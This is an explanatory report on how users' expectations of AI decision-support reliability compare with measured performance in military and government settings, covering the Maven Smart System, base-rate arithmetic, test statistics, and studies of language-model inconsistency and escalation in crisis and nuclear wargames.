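# Matching Expectations of AI Reliability to Actual Performance in Military and Government Decision Support

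## AI decision support, its users and what they expect of it

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to supply information, rankings or recommendations to a person making a decision. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone footage, summarise intelligence and compare plans of attack. Civilian agencies use them to score benefit claims or flag cases for inspection. The person still makes the decision, at least formally, but can rarely redo the software's work. The decision therefore depends a good deal on how often they believe the software is right, which they can greatly overestimate or underestimate.

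### The Maven Smart System

One well-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. US forces use it to combine intelligence, propose targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon AI chief's testimony to Congress.

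CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the system works. The version that US Central Command ran in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. Drone video, radar returns, signals intelligence and documents feed one map. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each potential target, and a human analyst reviews the label. A user can then select a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through surveillance feeds. Large language models answer questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model in that role. Klare's *AI Plays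 Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Stanley's testimony in May 2026 still gave "over 50 thousand", so the official counts are rough. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, drove much of the demand. Every US combatant command already had the platform by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands concerned, according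 to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). The Coast Guard included Maven in its modernisation plans in November, according to Harper's *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

Officials who praise Maven mostly cite its speed and volume. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran. The White House counted that many in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. CSIS cites a 2023–24 Army exercise series in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. CSIS also states that Maven can speed up targeting decisions with no loss of analytical rigour. That may be true, but a saving in staff does not establish it. None of these figures measures how often Maven's labels were correct.

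### Who holds an expectation, and what they see

At least seven groups of people form expectations of a tool like Maven, and they base them on quite different views of it.

- The vendor sees the code, its own trials and the demonstrations it stages for customers. Palantir also sees usage, and claims that Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. That is good evidence of demand and weak evidence of accuracy.
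- The programme office, which buys and fields the tool, sees totals and user complaints. Stanley told Congress that the question is no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to scale it to over three million users. He has also described a method of fielding software at about 80 percent success and then fixing it with its users, according to the trade outlet GovConWire. Someone who hears only the testimony will expect a more finished product than someone who knows the method. It is also hard to tell from outside who now answers for Maven. The Pentagon has renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office and in November declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme, as Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).
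- The tester runs the tool on cases with known answers and counts the errors. Nobody else on this list routinely has an answer key, though the key covers only the conditions of the test.
- The operator works with the tool directly and sees its output first. Operators learn its habits case by case, but they find out the truth for only some of the cases.
- The staff officer builds plans and briefings from output that an operator has already sifted.
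- The legal adviser judges whether a strike or a denial is lawful from a case file, which may or may not mark the facts that came from a model.
- The approving authority is the commander or official who authorises the action, often without having used the tool. Stanley describes Maven as a single pane of glass that serves everyone from the forward operator to the President, so some very senior people do look at the same map. A general who sees a target on that map still learns little about how many similar targets turned out to be something else.

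### Expected reliability, observed reliability and the gap

Expected reliability is how often a person believes the tool is right on a given task under given conditions. Observed reliability is how often the tool proves right on that task, under those conditions, when someone checks its output. The expectation gap is the difference:

expectation gap = expected reliability − observed reliability

If an operator believes that nine in ten vehicle labels are correct and a check finds that seven in ten are, the gap is +20 percentage points, meaning the operator expects too much. If the operator had believed five in ten, the gap would be −20 points.

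Calibration has to be judged for a specific task and set of conditions, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time over open desert and 65 percent of the time in towns, and its operator expects 80 percent everywhere. Over an even mix of the two, the average gap between expected and actual reliability is zero, yet the operator overestimates the detector by 15 percentage points in towns and underestimates it by 15 in the desert. Testers therefore try to state a tool's operating conditions, meaning the tasks, data, weather, terrain and adversary behaviour for which they have measured its performance. Outside those conditions, any expectation is a guess because nobody has measured the tool's reliability there.

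### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People often use "trust", "reliance" and "expected reliability" interchangeably. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much later work builds on, distinguishes the first two. Trust is, roughly, the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which in this setting means acting on the tool's output. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Expected reliability is one of the beliefs at the start of that chain.

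Trust in a tool and reliance on it do not always go together. An operator may trust a tool but not use it, because they lack time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. It seems just as possible for an operator to doubt a tool and rely on it anyway, for example when they have several hundred targets to get through before morning. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and means that it deserves to be trusted. It depends largely on observed reliability, but also on other qualities, such as resistance to tampering.

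Researchers do not always keep to these distinctions. They commonly measure trust by counting how often users follow the software's advice, which is a measure of reliance.

### Four outcomes

Each time a person receives a recommendation, it is right or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, or disuse. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to end up here |
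| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, or misuse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to end up here | Appropriate rejection: the human check works |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's wrong output or to miss what it fails to flag. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. They describe a flight-simulator experiment in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire alert, although the other engine readings were normal. The pilots also missed 55 percent of the failures that the automation did not announce. Errors of omission fit the table only if a tool's silence counts as advice that nothing is there.

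Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's output when it is right or better than the alternative. A tool that is wrong one time in four, for example, may still be more accurate than a tired analyst.

Both terms describe tendencies, which a single case cannot prove. Someone who follows a tool that is right 95 percent of the time will end up in the lower left cell about one time in twenty, even without bias. Telling bias from bad luck requires many decisions for which the right answers are known. The right-hand column is also harder to fill in than the left, because targets that were not struck may never have been checked.

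### Why the gap costs more in some missions

A gap of a few percentage points between expected and actual accuracy is a nuisance in most software, but in targeting it can mean hundreds of extra mistakes. If software had labelled all of the 13,000 targets in Iran, and reviewers had expected 95 percent of the labels to be right when only 90 percent were (both rates are invented), there would have been 1,300 mistakes instead of the 650 they expected.

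People who expect too much of a tool can strike the wrong building or cut off benefits to a family entitled to them. Critics of the Iran campaign have blamed over-reliance on AI for civilian deaths, though Klare notes that it is unclear what part, if any, AI played in the strike on a girls' school in Minab. Klare also quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who worries that human approval could become "a mere formality", which is a reasonable concern at 340 targets a day.

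People who expect too little ignore correct warnings. An air-defence crew discounts a real missile track, or a caseworker closes the file on a child whom the software rightly flagged. These losses attract less attention, partly because they look like ordinary bad luck. Telling everyone to be more sceptical, the obvious remedy for over-reliance, will tend to make people reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones, moving them from the left column of the table to the right in both rows. In missile defence, rejecting a correct warning can be as deadly as accepting a false one.

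### From cockpits to "calibrated trust"

The vocabulary comes from research on aircraft, ships and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (over-reliance), disuse (neglect) and abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work alongside it. They observed that disuse commonly results from false alarms, and that false alarms often result from ignoring the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is really there. If missile launchers are rare enough, even a detector that seldom errs on any one vehicle will produce mostly false launcher alerts, and crews will learn to dismiss them. Military research soon took up the terms misuse and disuse, which appear in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research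 Laboratory.

Lee and See then tied both failures to trust. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in while a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours and run aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Trust is well calibrated, a term they took from earlier work, when it matches the automation's capabilities. They added two finer requirements, resolution and functional specificity. Trust has good resolution when it changes about as much as capability does, and the trust of the operator who expects 80 percent everywhere does not. It has functional specificity when a person trusts particular functions rather than the product as a whole. A Maven user with such trust might accept the system's vehicle labels but doubt its language model's summary of a document.

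The military term "calibrated trust" means almost the same thing, trust that rises and falls with the tool's actual reliability. Konaev and colleagues say this trust should fit the machine's capabilities at that particular time and in that context. Their "trust gap" means too little trust, so it corresponds only to a negative expectation gap. US defence documents also use the term "justified confidence", which emphasises evidence. A commander's confidence is justified when test results support it, however strongly the commander feels it.

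One weakness of the idea is that much of the research behind it studied automation that follows fixed rules. Konaev and colleagues think the opacity of machine learning could make people trust it too readily or put them off using it altogether, but they do not settle which.

### Is trust the right concept?

Some writers hold that nobody can properly trust software. Balis and O'Neill (2022) set out this objection in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. On traditional definitions, trusting someone means believing in their goodwill as well as their competence, and there is no trust unless betrayal is possible. Narrow AI systems have no intentions, so on this view the word "trust" is misplaced. Others they cite go further and say that trust in AI is unnecessary, because engineers can design for accountability and institutions can hold people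 responsible for failures.

Balis and O'Neill keep the word "trust" but remove motive from its meaning. In their adapted sense, trust consists of certain expectations about the AI's performance. This is very close to expected reliability, so the disagreement becomes largely one of wording. They think commanders also need to trust the purpose, the inputs and the process, and that the organisation around the tool is the hardest thing to get right.

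In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol object to calibrated trust as a general-purpose goal, though not to the term itself. They imagine a hiker at a fork in foggy country with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is hurt. The tool was right and the hiker relied on it, but these facts do not settle whether the decision was good.

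Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs a correct answer to score the tool against, a standard that does not change, and a fixed list of options and goals. "Small-world" problems have all three, but "large-world" problems, where people do not fully know the goals or the possible outcomes, do not. In a large-world problem, handing the question to an AI is only one strategy among several, and the hiker might have done better to wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol concede that people find it hard to call a decision good after it has ended in a head injury, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

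Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and the hiker example is weaker than it looks. If the hiker took "shorter" to mean "safer", the expectation gap concerns a different task, and defining reliability for each task would catch it. The larger point still holds. Someone can check whether the vehicle in a yellow box is a launcher, but the question of which of four strike plans best serves the campaign may have no answer, even afterwards. A CSET review of AI tools for commanders similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, and it lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can fully remove. The expectation gap for such output has no definite size because nobody can supply the observed reliability. Parts of the output can still be checked, such as whether the aircraft at the top of the list had enough fuel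 to reach the target.

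## Measuring how reliable a tool is, and under which conditions

Measuring the gap between expected and actual reliability requires measuring how the tool performs, and a single percentage rarely captures that. Suppose a supplier calls a vehicle detector 90 percent accurate. A commander may take this to mean that 90 percent of the boxes on the screen contain a real target. It could equally mean that the detector finds 90 percent of the real targets, or that it correctly labels 90 percent of all objects, most of which are not targets. These three figures can differ widely for the same detector in the same week.

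### Why "90 percent accurate" settles little

Testers keep three rates separate:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the tool flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the tool flags anyway.
- The share of true alarms, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

An operator looking at an alarm mostly wants the share of true alarms. It depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

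share of true alarms = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent checks 10,000 objects in each of two places. Real targets make up 1 percent of the objects in the first place and 30 percent in the second.

| | 1% real targets | 30% real targets |
|---|---|---|
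| Real targets | 100 | 3,000 |
| Real targets flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Real targets missed | 10 | 300 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 495 | 350 |
| All alarms | 585 | 3,050 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 89% |
| Share of all objects labelled correctly | 95% | 93.5% |

The software is identical in both columns. An operator who hears "90 percent" and applies it to each alarm has an expectation gap of about +75 points at the first location and almost none at the second. Overall accuracy can't be used to detect this gap, since it is slightly higher where most alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would label 99 percent of objects correctly at the first location.

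Better engineering can only partly make up for a low base rate. For alarms at the first location to be as believable as those at the second, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.12 percent. Most detectors score each object and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more real targets.

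Military planners sometimes use the same arithmetic to justify a weaker detector. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Bateman and Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*, discuss why the US might accept one in a war in the western Pacific. Manson relays the argument that once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, nearly everything left in it is hostile. If so, the base rate is high and even a crude detector produces mostly true alarms. The argument fails if some civilian boats stay behind, and it doesn't account for friendly ships, which Manson mentions as a worry.

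### Maven's figures, and what changes them

Sensitivity and false-alarm rates are averages over whatever the testers filmed. The best-known public figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times story, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, links the drop below 30 percent to desert terrain, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as problems.

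These figures are out of date, and no newer overall accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has "by all accounts" improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no rate. The government probably has better numbers. According to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in Year of AI, Whitworth says*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which made Maven's image models, has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one from the Maven programme.

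The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret even as a record of past performance. "Correctly identified" could refer to more than one of the rates above, and the published numbers do not include the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the detector scored 70 percent in good conditions and 30 percent in bad ones, and a quarter of the test images came from bad conditions. The overall figure would be 60 percent. In a month when three-quarters of the images came from bad conditions, the same software would score 40 percent.

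Maven may still have been useful despite the comparison with analysts, because analysts could not watch all the footage, and people and software tend to miss different things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes an early raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

Earlier accuracy figures for Maven appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after the first combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections, apparently in Somalia, were wrong. The difference may reflect the two locations. But both figures could also be true of the same detector, because a detector can label 80 percent of all objects correctly and still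 be wrong in most of its detections.

A model's accuracy can vary greatly with location. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Adversaries can also worsen conditions deliberately. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged. This is an estimate of sensitivity, and he has little reason to understate it because he sells such systems.

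Developers can widen the conditions under which a tool works reliably, sometimes quickly. Manson describes how the US team supporting Ukraine in 2022 gathered more satellite images, called in the cloud companies and retrained algorithms overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The detections improved. But tests done before retraining measured the old model, so their results may not hold for the new one.

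### How little a clean test proves

A tool that passes every trial in a test may still fail fairly often. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves open at 95 percent confidence. For 300 trials:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

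When a tool completes a set of trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand at that confidence level, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

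The calculation also overstates the reliability that most real tests demonstrate. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 frames of one truck from one drone flight amount to little more than one trial. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If a tester spreads the 300 trials evenly over six kinds of terrain, each kind gets 50, and a perfect score on one kind is still consistent with a failure rate of about 6 percent there.

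Rare targets make the problem worse. If 1 percent of the objects in a 300-object test are real targets, the test contains only three. A detector that finds all three could still miss 63 percent of targets in general. Testers sensibly add far more targets than a drone would normally see, but this inflates the share of alarms that are correct, so someone has to recompute that share for the base rate in the field. A slide that reports "89 percent of alarms correct" from a test set that was 30 percent targets will badly mislead a unit searching for rare launchers.

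Field use produces many more cases than any test, but they count as evidence only if someone records when the tool contributed and what was really there. The US military does not always do so. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to find them. One strike that night killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said the military had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Without that information, nobody can tell whether to count the case as Maven's error or someone else's.

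### Wrong model or wrong data

It helps to separate model errors from data errors. In a model error, the input is accurate but the output is wrong, as when a detector labels a bus a missile launcher. In a data error, the software handles its input correctly but gives a wrong answer because the input is false or out of date.

According to a preliminary Pentagon investigation, outdated targeting data may have been responsible for the Minab school strike (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, carrying a Washington Post story). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said much the same. Even if the strike planners had used a flawless image model, an outdated entry in a target database could still have sent the missile to the same coordinates.

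Most accuracy tests measure only model error, because testers use inputs they have already checked. In the field, model error combines with errors in the input data. If a model is right 95 percent of the time on good records, and 90 percent of the records are good, only about 85.5 percent of outputs will be both correct and based on good records. The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Retraining the model does not correct an outdated database, and US targeting practice treats checking the underlying intelligence as a separate step, called target vetting, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes as optional.

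Bad training data causes model errors, because the fault is already in the software when someone uses it, even if the operator's input is perfect.

### Language models: the same question, different answers

An image detector normally gives the same answer when shown the same picture twice, but a language model often gives different answers to the same question. Language models write text piece by piece, selecting each piece at random from those they compute as likely. A setting called temperature controls how far the selection can stray from the most likely piece. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, though a small change in the question can still change the answer.

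Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured both effects on five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They described a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked the models to advise the American president. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored each pair for difference in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In their calibration runs, swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning of a text produced 0.37, so they took 0.25 as the threshold for a real difference in meaning.

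All five models gave answers that differed in substance. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first was to withdraw a destroyer for repairs and send no more personnel for now. The second was to spend $200 million on speeding up automated defences for the naval task force and to authorise flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia. Answers still differed at a temperature of 0.2, and they differed about as much at temperature zero when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. The paper's abstract suggests that rewording can affect answers more than random sampling does, but the detailed results support this only for larger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model.

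Some of this variation is harmless, because an open question can have several good answers. When the researchers added a specific incident, a misfire that killed people on the Chinese side, the answers varied less, perhaps because fewer responses made sense. But an officer who asks only once gets one confident plan and can't see the other nineteen answers.

Other experiments from 2024 looked at how aggressive language models' advice was. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings: models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, at times suddenly and without a reliable pattern.

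Newer models remain inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and used them to test eight models released in 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed the countries and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of options shown in random order.

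On the escalation prompts, all five runs agreed only 43 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of these prompts, a model gave a nuclear answer (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement was higher on arms control, at 65 percent, and nearly complete on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, which the models almost always advised against.

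The 43 percent figure overstates the instability, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt would produce five matching answers on only about 44 percent of prompts. But such a model would give at least four matching answers on 84 percent of prompts, and the eight models did so on only 67 percent. So the models hardly vary on some prompts, while on others their answer is close to a coin toss. A user cannot tell from one run which kind of prompt they have written.

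A consistent model can still make dangerous choices. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. The country being advised also made a large difference. Averaged over the eight models, 31 percent of nuclear answers came when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this may partly reflect real doctrine. Even so, a staff that tests a model only on American decisions learns little about how it will behave when playing the enemy.

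Test format affects the results too. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had frontier models lead opposing states through simulated nuclear crises, choosing from 30 ranked options, the highest of which was strategic nuclear war. According to Jensen and colleagues, Payne found that the norm against nuclear use did not restrain the models, and that under pressure they reduced their violence but never made concessions. In the benchmark, by contrast, every model avoided nuclear use in at least 98 percent of escalation answers. A contest over many turns and a single multiple-choice question evidently measure different things. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 39 percent of the others, mostly to combine options or attach conditions. None of these experiments can show how a language model would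 behave inside Maven, where it has different instructions, documents and tools.

### False statements, stated confidence and updates

A language model can also write false statements as fluently as true ones. An analyst can check a wrong yellow box against the picture beneath it, but checking an invented unit number in a summary means going back to the source documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Longer summaries are also more likely to contain an error. If each statement has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a summary with 50 statements has only about a 60 percent chance of being free of error. A tester can therefore report the same tool as 99 percent or 60 percent reliable, depending on whether the unit is the statement or the summary, and neither figure accounts for what the summary left out.

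Tools would be more helpful if they could indicate which of their outputs were doubtful. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each label, and a language model can be prompted to give one. A score is well calibrated if about 90 percent of all outputs marked 90 percent turn out to be right. An experimental Air Force target-recognition program was badly calibrated. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One report, says that the program did well in perfect conditions but very poorly after a subtle change. It was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. This is one old experimental program, but the problem is general. A model's confidence is based on the examples it learned from, so the score is least dependable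 in unfamiliar conditions, when an operator would most want to rely on it.

Asking a language model the same question several times can also help show how reliable its answers are. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research showing that when the answers disagree, they are more likely to be made up. Asking five times takes little effort, and disagreement is a good reason to check. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake each time.

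The model itself also changes. Jensen and colleagues say that their findings hold only for the versions they tested. In Maven, the whole model can be replaced. Palantir says its software can work with many different models, and CSIS reports that federal agencies had six months to comply with the order to drop Claude. A user may see the same screen and chat window before and after such a switch. Any test of how well the old model summarised documents, or how often it recommended escalation, then describes a model no longer in use. The new model may well be better, but someone has to repeat the tests to find out.

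### Scoring a plan

Benk and Sokol point out that some questions have no correct answer to score a tool against, and a similar problem arises in military use. C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College, in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), accepts reliability scores for software that classifies objects or describes current conditions. He thinks they work less well for plans and for predictions of enemy behaviour, which nobody can verify in advance.

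Even the outcome of a plan may not show whether the tool's advice was good, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a spurious pattern in the data can succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between "puzzles", which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and "mysteries", which have no right answer.

The Air Force's DASH trials show what testers can measure about planning software. In DASH-2, in 2025, software and human staff proposed ways to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests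 Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example in which a plan paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Testers can check for that mistake, so they can mark that part of a plan right or wrong.

The Air Force's own account of DASH-2 was more favorable. ExecutiveGov's *DASH 2 Demonstrates AI’s Role in Battlefield Decision Advantage in Recent Experiment* reports that two partners' tools offered more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, with accuracy on par with humans. In one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to 90 percent. As a test of reliability, 6,000 answers to 20 problems are closer to 20 trials than to 6,000. An adjustment chosen after seeing the failures also has to be tested on new problems before anyone can rely on the 90 percent figure.

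The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool's plans in DASH-3 were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent for plans by people, who took around 19 minutes. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that his team saw no hallucinations (Breaking Defense, 2026). These results are evidence that software can do better than a hurried staff at fitting together fuel, timing, routes and weapons. But choosing the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate how well it will do next time. Viability is also a minimum standard, because a plan with enough fuel and the right weapons can still strike the wrong thing or provoke a response that leaves everyone worse off.

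Pfaff instead proposes asking whether people and software together fit their environment. In each cycle, commanders would judge whether the system picks up what matters, offers plausible explanations and improves with feedback. He compares this with predators, which need to catch only enough of what they chase to survive. The proposal usefully judges the whole staff along with the software, but it gives a commander little to measure. The predator comparison also partly undercuts it, because catching enough prey is a success rate that an animal learns from many hunts, while a headquarters may get only one or two chances at a major campaign.

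Forecasts are easier to test than Pfaff allows, provided they are specific. Testers can score "The brigade will cross the river by Friday, 80 percent likely" with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The forecast scores 0.04 if the brigade crosses and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The average over a few hundred such forecasts shows whether the tool's probabilities are worth considering. Testers cannot score "The enemy intends to escalate" this way until someone defines what would count as escalation and sets a deadline.

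Acting on a forecast can also make it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. A tool might predict that an enemy brigade will cross a river, and the commander might respond by moving artillery to the riverbank. If the brigade then stays where it is, the tool may have been wrong, or the artillery may have deterred the crossing.

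## How operators form and revise their expectations

Operators have some expectation of a tool's reliability before they check any of its output. They then revise that expectation based partly on whether the tool proves right and partly on how convincing its output looks. If they always learned whether the output was correct, their expectation would gradually approach the tool's observed reliability. In intelligence and targeting, however, they often find out months later or never.

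### Where starting beliefs come from

An operator may first see a tool in a vendor's demonstration. The vendor chooses the cases, so a good demonstration shows that the tool can work but gives little idea of how often it will. Colleagues have seen it used on real work, though they are probably more likely to retell a spectacular catch or blunder than a hundred routine labels. If a sales slide, a briefing and a colleague's recommendation all come from the same trial, an operator who counts them as three pieces of evidence will be too confident.

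People also bring expectations from consumer products. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a War on the Rocks article by two serving US officers and a researcher, cites a Pew survey in which 82 percent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it. But stated wariness is a poor guide to behaviour, since drivers using Tesla's Autopilot have fallen asleep at the wheel even though Tesla tells them to watch the road. A good record with one product can also create unearned confidence in the next. According to the same article, Boeing trusted the 737 Max's flight-control software because earlier systems had been reliable, and two fatal crashes followed. An officer who has been satisfied with a chatbot's email drafts may similarly place too much trust in its summary of intercepted messages, where a wrong name matters more and is harder to notice.

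People don't simply adopt a reliability figure they hear, even though test results ought to be the best source. Hutchinson and colleagues had students classify ships on a screen with help from an automated aid. After each ship, the students estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next one. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) fitted mathematical models of learning to the data from three of these experiments. In one experiment, the researchers told students that the aid had been right 90 percent of the time. These students' starting beliefs were 77 to 84 percent according to the best-fitting model, so they apparently discounted the claim. For students who heard nothing about reliability, the estimated starting beliefs ranged from 58 to 78 percent. These estimates are rough, since both extremes came from groups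 in the same experiment that had not yet seen the aid do anything.

Senior leaders send conflicting messages about AI. In May 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*, 2026). In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, *'Let the AI do it'*, 2026). Operators can't learn from either remark how often a particular tool is right.

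Kendall also expects simulations and exercises to be key to boosting operators' trust in the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Stassis's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). That could work well if the simulated aircraft fail about as often as the real ones. But a simulation in which they always succeed would also boost trust, whether or not the real aircraft were reliable. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) similarly describes the Air Force's task as getting leaders and operators "comfortable" with AI agents, which is a different aim from giving them accurate expectations.

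### How convincing the output looks

Operators can also judge a language model's reliability by its writing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much readers can learn this way. Each of 301 participants, recruited online, read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer), which participants did not see.

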